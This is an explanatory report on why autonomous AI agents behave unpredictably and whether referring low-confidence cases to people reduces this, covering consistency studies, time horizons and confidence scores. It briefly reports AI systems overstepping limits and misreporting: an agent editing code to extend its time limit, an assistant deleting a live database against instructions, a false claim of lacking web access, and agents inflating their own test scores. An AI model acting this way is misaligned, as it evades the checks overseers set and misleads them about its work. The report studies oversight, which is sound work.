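# Unpredictable Behaviour in Highly Autonomous AI Agents and Whether Referring Low-Confidence Cases to Humans Reduces It

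## Autonomy, unpredictability and escalation

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools to act on the world, for example by running code, editing files, browsing websites, sending messages or spending money. Companies and private users give agents work that ranges from fixing software to answering customers, often for long stretches in which nobody checks each step, and it is hard to predict what an agent will do. A common safeguard is to let the agent act alone when its confidence is high and have it escalate the decision, or pass it to a person, when its confidence is low. This appeals to people partly because it resembles what a careful junior employee does. Whether escalation makes agents less unpredictable is hard to settle, partly because people use "unpredictable" to mean several different things.

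### From a goal to actions

Most current agents combine a large language model (a system that learns from text and writes text in reply) with software that carries out what the model writes. Passi and Singh describe how the two parts work together in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A user states a goal in plain language, and the model interprets it and breaks it into steps. An "action layer" then executes the steps using the files, databases and outside services it can reach, and the model adapts its plan to the resulting data and errors. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes, gets stuck or stops for user input. A run is one attempt at a task, from instruction to finish.

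Errors can enter when the model turns the goal into a plan and when the software turns the plan into actions. Passi and Singh call the distance between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". Some gap is unavoidable because the user delegates the choice of procedure as well as the labour, and may learn what the agent chose only afterwards.

One of their examples comes from the company Sakana AI, which in 2024 introduced a system called The AI Scientist to run research projects from idea to written paper. The testers had set a time limit on experiments. When an experiment ran over, they wanted the system to make it faster, but the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. That would have let the experiment finish, but only by allowing the longer run that the limit was meant to prevent.

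### Autonomy is a setting

An agent's autonomy is how far it chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding or approving them. Calling an agent autonomous does not imply that it has a will of its own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, also uses the word only to mean automation without a human in the loop.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. They describe five ways of designing an agent with the same model and tools to handle the same request, a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. Each design represents one level, named after the user's role.

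| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarises pages on request and completes lines of code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent edit one plan and divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which literature deserves a closer look. The user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take over. |
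| 4 | Approver | The agent goes ahead until it meets an obstacle it cannot get past or an action for which the user requires approval, such as logging in to a site. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report alone. The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch. |

Autonomy is separate from ability, so a mediocre agent that runs unattended on a narrow job has more autonomy than a very able one that must consult its user before every action. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends on the tools an agent has. Their example is an agent that works through sums in the background all day with a calculator as its only tool. Nobody supervises it, but it could do very little harm.

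Some products let users choose how much autonomy an agent has. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can change its autonomy with a keyboard shortcut, according to the manual page *Choose a permission mode*. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions instead of the user. The same model can do the programming in both modes.

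Levels 2, 3 and 4 all depend on the agent turning to a person at the right time. Feng, McDonald and Zhang largely leave open when an agent should consult, how it can reliably tell which actions are consequential, and how to stop an approver from rubber-stamping requests.

### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

An agent can be unpredictable because its behaviour varies from one run to the next. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models repeatedly on 19 tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. The agents mostly picked the same tools in the same order, with an average consistency score of 0.87. They were less consistent in what they passed to those tools, such as a search term or a date, where the score was 0.69.

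Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found that an agent's behaviour varied between runs even when it had only three tools: one to search for documents, one to read them and one to submit an answer. Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions, with some randomness allowed in their output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied least, with an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per ten runs on the same question, and Llama 3.1 70B varied most, with 4.2.

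Another complaint is that nobody can tell beforehand which run will fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a success rate does not capture this. Two agents may each succeed on 90% of tasks. If one always fails on the same kind of task, its users can learn to do those tasks themselves. If the other fails at random, its users have to check everything or accept the failures.

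Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent an agent's outcomes are on a task with the score (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give only 0.36, which reflects how hard it is to predict which run will fail. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two standard tests, one of general assistance and one of customer service. Consistency of outcome remained low in all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose a good deal.

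People also call a system unpredictable when they know its goals but cannot foresee the specific actions it will take. Yampolskiy (2019) defines the term this way in *Unpredictability of AI*. Chess is the standard illustration. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) observes that a weak player cannot guess Garry Kasparov's next move but can still predict that Kasparov will win. The essay also describes a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot foresee any of the turns but is confident of the destination.

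Yampolskiy offers a short proof that this kind of ignorance is permanent for any system smarter than every human. If a person could predict all of the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption. But the proof covers only exact prediction by an unaided mind. Someone with a copy of a chess program can find out its next move by running the copy. Yampolskiy also accepts that statistical prediction remains possible. His more useful point for this report is that a system can surprise people without being smarter than they are, because it may search among options that people tend to overlook.

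Finally, the severity of a failure may have no known limit. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation authority aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Tests of agents usually report a success rate, which counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. An assistant made by the software company Replit did delete a database that was in live use, against explicit instructions. Rabanser and colleagues leave their safety measures out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine on average.

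A strong chess program is unpredictable in its means, since its moves surprise even its developers. Yet it reliably wins, so there are few failures to predict, and the worst it can do is lose a game, because it controls only the pieces. Whether it would play the same game twice hardly matters. There is no reason to refer its moves to a person, and a supervisor who vetoed every move that looked strange would probably make the program play worse.

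An agent that fails a task in the same way every time earns a perfect consistency score on the formula above. Anyone who has seen it fail can predict the next failure, but a user who gives it the task for the first time gets no warning. Repeating the run does not reveal the error, because the result is the same each time. The severity of the error depends on the task, and could range from a wrong footnote to a wrong payroll.

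In Mehta's experiment, agents behaved nearly identically across runs but answered wrongly on between 5.5% and 10% of questions, depending on the model. These consistent failures made up 61% of the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent of the four models, and 25% of those of Llama 3.1 70B. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because an annotator who reviewed the consistent failures on the hardest questions found that about 30% were correct answers worded differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

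### An everyday case of escalation

Suppose a household has an agent that pays its bills. For each bill, the agent produces a confidence score, its estimate of the chance that paying is correct, and the household has set a threshold of 90%. An electricity bill from the usual supplier for roughly the usual amount scores 98%, so the agent pays it. The next bill from the same supplier is ten times as large and scores 60%, so the agent holds the payment and messages the owner, who finds a stray digit in the meter reading.

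If 40 bills come in a month and four fall below the threshold, the agent handles 90% of them without a person, a share known as its coverage. With a higher threshold, the owner would see more bills and save less time. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice that copies the supplier's layout and asks for the usual amount. The score is 97%, so the agent pays it and the owner never sees it.

Escalation in this sense depends on how sure the agent is, while a permission prompt usually depends on the kind of action. A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve one action before the agent takes it. The household could have asked for one before every payment, however ordinary. Real products often mix the two.

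Rabanser and colleagues trace the principle to aviation and nuclear power, where systems often switch to a safe mode once uncertainty passes a set level. Engineers in those fields also work out in advance how a system can fail, and the US nuclear regulator models thousands of possible failures in a reactor. Designers of an agent that accepts any request in plain language have no comparable list to start from.

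### How people supervised agents in early 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studies how much autonomy people grant to agents outside the laboratory. It uses two sources of data. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) made through the interface that other companies use to build Anthropic's Claude models into their software. This sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could see each action only in isolation. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, including a sample of 500,000, though nearly all of them concerned programming.

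The study measures how long Claude works in one turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. Because it rose without jumps when new models came out, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed. This fits the view that autonomy and capability can change separately. However, the finding applies only to the longest turns, since almost every percentile below the 99th hardly changed.

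Experienced users gave Claude more autonomy than beginners did, but they also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

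That is plausible, but the study mentions other explanations. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people learning where the setting was. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of who is supervising. The interruption rate also doesn't measure whether people interrupted in time.

Data from other companies' software are less reassuring, with some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper limits because Claude, which classified the calls, tended to overestimate human involvement. Claude also classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

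The most relevant result for escalation is that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions also increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude "may not be stopping at the right moments" and may ask needless questions. This caveat is important because one cannot tell from a count of questions whether Claude asked them in the turns that would otherwise have gone wrong.

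Claude's reasons for stopping suggest that many of its questions had little to do with danger. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather test results or diagnostic information in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13% and to ask for missing credentials in 12%. It asked for approval before acting in only 11%.

The setting in which users made these choices has since changed. A later Anthropic analysis, covering sessions up to April 2026, puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, which is a lot of time to spend approving actions one by one. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most individual and team subscribers would start in auto mode, in which a model allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. The company extended the change to most of its Claude apps in October. The February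 study's figures therefore come from a period when users approved actions by hand unless they chose otherwise, whereas automated review is now the default for new users.

### The case for escalation in five premises

The argument that referring low-confidence cases to people makes autonomous agents safer needs all of the following to be true:

1. Greater autonomy makes an agent's behaviour less predictable.
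2. Confidence scores identify the cases that will go wrong.
3. A threshold that people can afford sends the harmful cases to a person.
4. The person catches them.
5. Stepping in improves the outcome.

The premise that greater autonomy makes agents' behaviour harder to predict explains why people would want a safeguard. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by the legal blog Inside Privacy, warns of a different problem, which is that agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. This would be true even if every failure were foreseeable, so it does not show that behaviour has become harder to predict.

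The remaining premises concern whether escalation works, and they matter more for some of the four meanings of "unpredictable" than for others. Escalation is aimed mainly at failures that nobody can foresee, so it depends on a confidence score that can predict them. The score should be well calibrated, so that cases given 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time, and it should discriminate well, so that failures score lower than successes. Escalation does not make the agent more consistent from run to run, although disagreement between runs can be used to calculate the score. It limits the severity of failures only if the agent is also unsure about the worst actions. It helps little when the agent uses unfamiliar means, because the reviewer must still work out whether a strange-looking step is a mistake or a good move.

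Even if a confidence score identifies errors well, the threshold could still let a harmful action through, because the score estimates how likely an action is to be right, not how much damage it would do if it were wrong. The household's forged invoice got through this way because the one payment that mattered had a high score. Raising the threshold lowers the risk but takes more human attention, which is limited.

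Passi and Singh argue from their fieldwork that people can intervene usefully after a handover only if they know what the system can and cannot do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than a poor one, because people grow complacent, and a reviewer who approves nearly every prompt is a weak check. Even an alert reviewer may not do better than the agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang acknowledge that when material is too complex for the user to follow, a person's involvement may introduce errors the agent would have avoided. The measure that matters is the intervention value, which is the expected outcome if someone steps in minus the expected outcome if the agent carries on, and it can be negative.

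Referral helps only when every premise holds, so moderate weaknesses in several of them compound. Take 100 harmful actions, and suppose that 80 fall below the confidence threshold, that the reviewer stops 80% of those, and that stopping them improves matters 80% of the time. Referral then helps in about 51 of the 100 cases, although each rate would be respectable on its own. This calculation assumes that each rate stays the same whatever happens at the other steps, which may be optimistic, because a reviewer who relies on the agent's own account of a case is likely to miss what the agent missed.

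## Why greater autonomy makes behaviour harder to predict

The simplest reason to expect autonomous agents to be hard to predict is that probabilities also multiply within a single run. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, independently of the other steps, and must get every step right to succeed. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for 100. With 99.9% reliability per step, it would complete 100 steps about 90% of the time. A difference of 0.9 percentage points per step, which is hard to notice in any one step, therefore determines whether the agent usually fails or usually succeeds at a 100-step task.

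This calculation gives the failure rate over many runs, but not which runs will fail or at which step. A single run is hardest to predict when success and failure are equally likely, which for the 99% agent happens at about 69 steps. Beyond that, extra steps make the outcome easier to predict because the agent becomes increasingly likely to fail. At 500 steps, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. People probably stop giving agents work that nearly always fails, so most real tasks lie in the range where extra steps add uncertainty.

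### When errors are not independent

Real agents can notice and correct their errors. If the 99% agent repairs nine out of ten of its errors before they do damage, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 100 steps is about 90%. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, read a sample of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake than older ones, which tended to repeat the failed action. The newer models still struggled in settings without clear feedback, where an agent has little information to help it correct itself.

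Errors can also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose the agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of the steps in the other half, so that its average error rate is still 1%. It will complete all the easy 100-step tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or 57% overall. A user who can tell easy tasks from hard ones can predict the outcomes far better than one who knows only the average error rate.

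Within a run, one error can lead to others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model makes more errors after seeing its earlier ones. Hiding all but the most recent turns improved results significantly, but this works only when later steps do not depend on much earlier ones. Telling the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), summarising this research, reports that self-conditioning occurs regardless of model size but disappears when the model reasons before answering. Most leading models now do this, so the effect may matter less than it did.

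### A half-life for agents

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) asked in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* why an agent that can do an 8-hour task cannot do a 16-hour one, which might look like two 8-hour tasks in a row. He answered that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. This assumption fitted METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

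If an agent were equally likely to fail at each moment of a task, its success rate would fall exponentially as tasks got longer. It would have a half-life *h*, equal to its time horizon, and its chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* would be 0.5 raised to the power *t*/*h*. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Users would have to limit tasks to about a third of the half-life for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%.

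If this account is right, long tasks consist of many subtasks, failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that lasted an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, though pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

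Even in 2025, a constant failure rate did not fit METR's data perfectly. It would make the 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR found it four to six times shorter. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord has since dropped the constant rate, concluding in 2026 that an agent's failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

Zhao proves that METR's curve cannot establish that the failure rate falls during a task either. If every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others of the same length, the average success rate falls quickly at first, as the agent fails the hard tasks, and then slowly, because only the easy ones remain. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. Zhao adds that the curve is also compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task. To find out how the failure rate changes, researchers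 have to run the same task several times or check the steps within a run.

Zhao compared the same steps done alone and as the first half of a longer task, using chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made eight attempts at each of 100 chains of 24 steps, and eight more at the same chains extended to 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when they were the first half. With another open model, gpt-oss-20b, and chains twice as long, the gap was more than 30 percentage points. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Errors were also more frequent in the second half of the long chains than in the first. Artificial arithmetic is very different from a day of software work, but the experiment shows that a long task can be harder than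 the same steps done separately.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) used 10,664 runs to compare ways that agents' success could decline as tasks get longer. A constant failure rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and type of task. In the other eight, success stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed. A user who knows where the collapse begins can keep tasks shorter than that, but with a constant failure rate no length is safe. Human checks are equally useful throughout a run if the failure rate is constant, but more useful later if it rises.

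### Vague instructions

These models of error assume that each step has a right answer. But agents with more autonomy often receive only a brief goal, which they may not interpret the same way twice. Four of the 19 tasks in Yagubyan's experiment were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". Consistency in the choice and order of tools fell from 0.89 on clear tasks to 0.79 on vague ones. Consistency in tool inputs fell further, from 0.72 to 0.52, and was affected more by the vagueness of the task than by the choice of model.

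Much of this variation was harmless. Differences in search terms or date formats did not predict failure, but differences in the choice of tools did. Agents were right 90% of the time in the cases where they used their tools most consistently, and 61% of the time in the others. About 60% of the differences between runs began at the first or second step, though the tasks took only two or three steps on average.

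Agents can behave unpredictably even when their instructions are clear. Rabanser and colleagues had a model reword each instruction without changing its meaning. In separate runs, they made the agents' tools fail at random. Most agents still performed well with the faulty tools, but many did worse on the reworded instructions. A user therefore cannot assume that "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" will lead to the same behaviour.

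### Actions that change the situation

An agent's actions change the conditions for its later steps. A chatbot that gives a poor answer can start fresh with the next question, but an agent that has renamed a folder or sent a message has to continue from there. Two runs that differ slightly at the start can therefore end very differently.

Very small differences may be enough to change what an agent does. Rabanser and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random their word choice is, to zero wherever the model allowed it, and the agents' behaviour still varied. Possible causes include rounding in the computer's arithmetic and how busy the server is. In an agent, a different word can mean a different command, which may leave different files for the next step.

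The situation an agent faces is even harder to foresee when it involves other agents, especially ones acting for someone else. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents with private documents and separate clients had to cooperate, negotiate or compete. Whether an agent contacted another depended heavily on how its task was worded. Agents tended to ask for a missing document when the instructions named who held it, but otherwise they often carried on without it.

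No agent in these runs checked another agent's factual claim against a source. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser was disabled, although it could have fetched pages by running a command. False reports like this spread through a group and discouraged the other agents from trying again. A person who launches one agent therefore depends on the least reliable agent in the group, which may belong to a stranger.

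Adding agents as a check may help less than expected. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together. If two agents each miss 10% of errors and fail independently, only 1% of errors will get past both, but with two copies of one model the figure could be nearly 10%. Pan and colleagues also describe hierarchies in which agents completed more tasks but overstepped their authority more often as work passed down through more levels.

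### Fewer corrections by people

The more autonomous an agent is, the fewer chances people have to correct it. If each step is 99% reliable, about 10% of ten-step stretches contain an error. If a competent person reviews the work after every ten steps, the agent can build on an error for at most nine more steps. Without reviews, an error at step 5 of 100 can affect the remaining 95.

Reviews also leave people with less to predict. Someone who approves each action sees it beforehand and only has to judge its consequences, whereas someone who hands over a whole project has to foresee at the outset everything the agent might do. This is the most direct argument that autonomy makes behaviour harder to predict, because it applies even if the agent behaves identically in both cases. It also explains why Rabanser and colleagues want reliability standards to rise with autonomy. They argue that an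 agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

### Vingean uncertainty

Skill can make an agent hard to predict even if it never makes a mistake. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that writers face this difficulty whenever they imagine minds greater than their own. For example, an observer who learns that a chess player such as Kasparov is stronger than expected becomes less sure which moves he will make but more sure that he will win.

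In a line that Yampolskiy uses as an epigraph, Yudkowsky distinguishes this creative surprise from the noise of a random number generator. Knowing more about a random number generator's purpose does not help predict what its numbers will achieve, because its output is not directed at any goal.

Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can foresee every decision of a smarter system is also about not knowing what means the system will use. Yampolskiy adds in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that prediction is especially limited when a very advanced system works in a novel domain, presumably because its past behaviour is a poorer guide there. Both arguments give reason to expect unfamiliar methods, but not variation between runs, random failures or unlimited damage.

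Intelligence is separate from autonomy. A chess program that only recommends moves is as hard to predict as one that plays them, but people can review a recommendation before anyone acts on it. A capable agent that acted alone on the wrong goal would be dangerous, but its failures would be consistent.

### Systematic error and noise

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent AI failures are in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same questions many times and split each model's error into a systematic part and a random part:

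error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means all of its error comes from variance.

For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests the agent's code passed on each attempt. An agent that passes the same half of the tests every time has zero variance, and therefore zero error-incoherence. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each test on each attempt has an error of 0.5. Squared bias and variance each contribute 0.25 of that, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. Both agents pass half of the tests on average, but a user can learn to expect only the first agent's failures.

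The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, generally with at least 30 samples per question. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge from two standard tests, GPQA and MMLU. They also tried to fix real software problems from the SWE-bench test and answered safety questions, including some about being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues also trained models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function.

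Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning on the multiple-choice questions and with the number of actions on the software problems. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could have explained the result. To test this, Hägele and colleagues compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although accuracy was similar. Difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison does not show that length causes incoherence, since incoherence may itself lead an agent to take more steps.

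When the researchers instead raised the models' reasoning budget so they could think for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning is therefore not harmful in itself. Averaging several answers helped more. When Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini, its variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Agents can rarely use this method for actions, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

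Making models larger had mixed effects. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones, which counts against any general claim that more capable models are harder to predict. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In the mathematical task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

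Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more consistent. If a model's error falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, its variance falls from 0.10 to 0.04. The models in these experiments also date from 2025 and are well behind the best ones now in use.

### Consistency across model generations

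The tests by Rabanser and colleagues include newer models, up to mid-2026. Their consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate. The score is demanding, since a success rate of 0.9 gives only 0.64 and a rate of 0.5 gives 0. Measuring *p* from five runs raises the score slightly on average, because chance makes five runs look more alike than the true success rate implies. An agent with a true rate of 0.5 would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, and one with a true rate of 0.9 would score about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

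Even so, consistency was low, and overall reliability improved only slightly and unevenly. Over two years of new models, reliability rose moderately on the customer service test, whose 26 tasks are fairly structured, but barely rose on the general assistance test, whose 165 tasks are more open-ended. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structure makes consistent behaviour easier, though the tests also differ in other ways. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways.

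Some inconsistency may arise because agents are becoming more capable. An agent that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency. If a better model succeeds half the time, the score drops to 0, even though users are better off. If this were the main cause, consistency should be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues considered this pattern but found that consistency typically rose or fell steadily with difficulty. In most models, however, the cost of a run became less predictable on harder tasks.

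*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of a set of data tasks, compared with 78% to 79% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2. However, three runs can miss a lot of variation, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will give three identical outcomes 73% of the time. Sonnet's consistent outcomes also included 28 tasks that it failed in every run.

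### Longer time horizons

Agents are improving rapidly at long tasks, which should make any given task more predictable. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

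Ord's formula gives a rough estimate of how longer horizons affect reliability. An agent with a one-hour horizon, about the best available in early 2025, completes a one-hour task half the time. An agent with a 24-hour horizon would complete it 97% of the time, but would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 21 minutes. If users responded to the improvement by giving it 24-hour tasks, it would again fail half the time, with far more work at stake.

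The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

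Progress also looks slower outside METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Newsroom America reported that METR also found weaker results on tasks that require judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. Longer horizons on checkable tasks are therefore limited evidence that models will behave consistently on vague requests, where Yagubyan found the least consistency.

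### Changing only the autonomy

Most of these studies vary task length, task difficulty or model size, and the agent works alone in every condition. In everyday use, greater autonomy tends to come with longer and harder tasks, so people can easily mistake the effects of length and difficulty for effects of autonomy.

Some experiments come closer to isolating autonomy by changing how much the prompt leaves to the agent. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), an agent attempted 12 tasks with both brief and detailed prompts. It passed 24 of 49 checkpoints with the brief prompts and 34 with the detailed ones. However, the detailed prompts also supplied useful information, such as where to find files, and the experiment measured success rather than variation between runs.

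Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) measured variation in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*. They asked agents to build a model that predicts financial market returns, using data with the names and dates hidden. They used ten prompts that left progressively more decisions to the agent. The most restrictive prompt specified the type of model and let the agent choose only which data to feed it. The loosest asked only for a model that "scores high". Four Claude models each made five attempts at every prompt, using the same data and software.

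The agents did not become steadily more erratic as they gained freedom. Scores were usually between 0.10 and 0.14, and the typical spread between runs of one model was 0.019 with the most restrictive prompt, 0.008 with the seventh and 0.028 with the loosest. The largest spreads came from a few very poor runs. Agents that could choose any method mostly chose the same one. On the fifth to ninth prompts, 99 of 100 runs used gradient-boosted trees, either alone or with other methods. This standard technique combines many simple decision rules. The two strongest models also scored higher with more freedom, while the other two barely changed.

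Agents can also behave consistently when they have no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), agents given no assignment started projects in all six runs of GPT-5 and o3 and turned to philosophy in all three runs of Claude Opus. The samples are tiny, but they show that a model can have strong habits without instructions.

These results weaken the claim that freedom of choice by itself makes agents vary more. They do not show whether less supervision does, because the prompts changed how much the agents could decide, not how often a person approved their actions. A direct test would vary the number of approvals while keeping the task, tools and instructions the same, and would repeat each version many times. For now, the main reasons to think greater autonomy makes behaviour harder to predict are that it tends to come with longer tasks, vaguer instructions and rarer corrections,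 and that a person handing over a whole task has much more to foresee.

Bencsik and colleagues found that freedom could affect how accurately agents judged their own work. In 162 runs, the agent reported a score from its own tests of its model, and in 39 of them that score exceeded the real one by more than 0.2. In most of those 39 runs, the agent had tested its model on randomly chosen days too close to the training days, which made prediction look easier than it was. When the prompt prescribed a sound way of testing, no agent overstated its score by more than 0.05. Anyone who used the agents' own scores to decide which models to trust would have favoured many of the runs with the worst testing.

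## How an agent's confidence is measured and how well it predicts failure

Bencsik and colleagues found that agents' scores for their own work can be misleading, but developers can also measure confidence without relying on self-ratings. For escalation to work, the scores must identify likely failures early enough for a person to act.

### Where confidence scores come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a command gives the probability of the whole command. This product shrinks as commands get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is the *n*th root of the product for a command of *n* tokens. Calculating it requires no extra call to the model. However, it measures the probability of the exact wording, so if the model splits its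 probability between two equally good commands, either one gets a low score.

Developers can also ask the agent how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task, which takes one extra call. On the general assistance test, they prompted agents to consider whether they had met errors, found the question ambiguous or checked their answer against several sources. They chose this method because most users of leading models cannot see token probabilities or other model internals.

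Agreement between repeated runs can also serve as a confidence score. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, had agents repeat each task three times and compared the repeats with the original run. One measure divides the number of kinds of action that two runs share by the number that appear in either. If one run searches, reads and pays, and another searches and pays, the overlap is 2/3. Another measure uses a second model to judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. Measuring agreement takes a lot of computation because the agent has to repeat the whole task, and if the actions are real payments or emails, the repeats need a simulated environment. It also misses errors that the agent makes every time.

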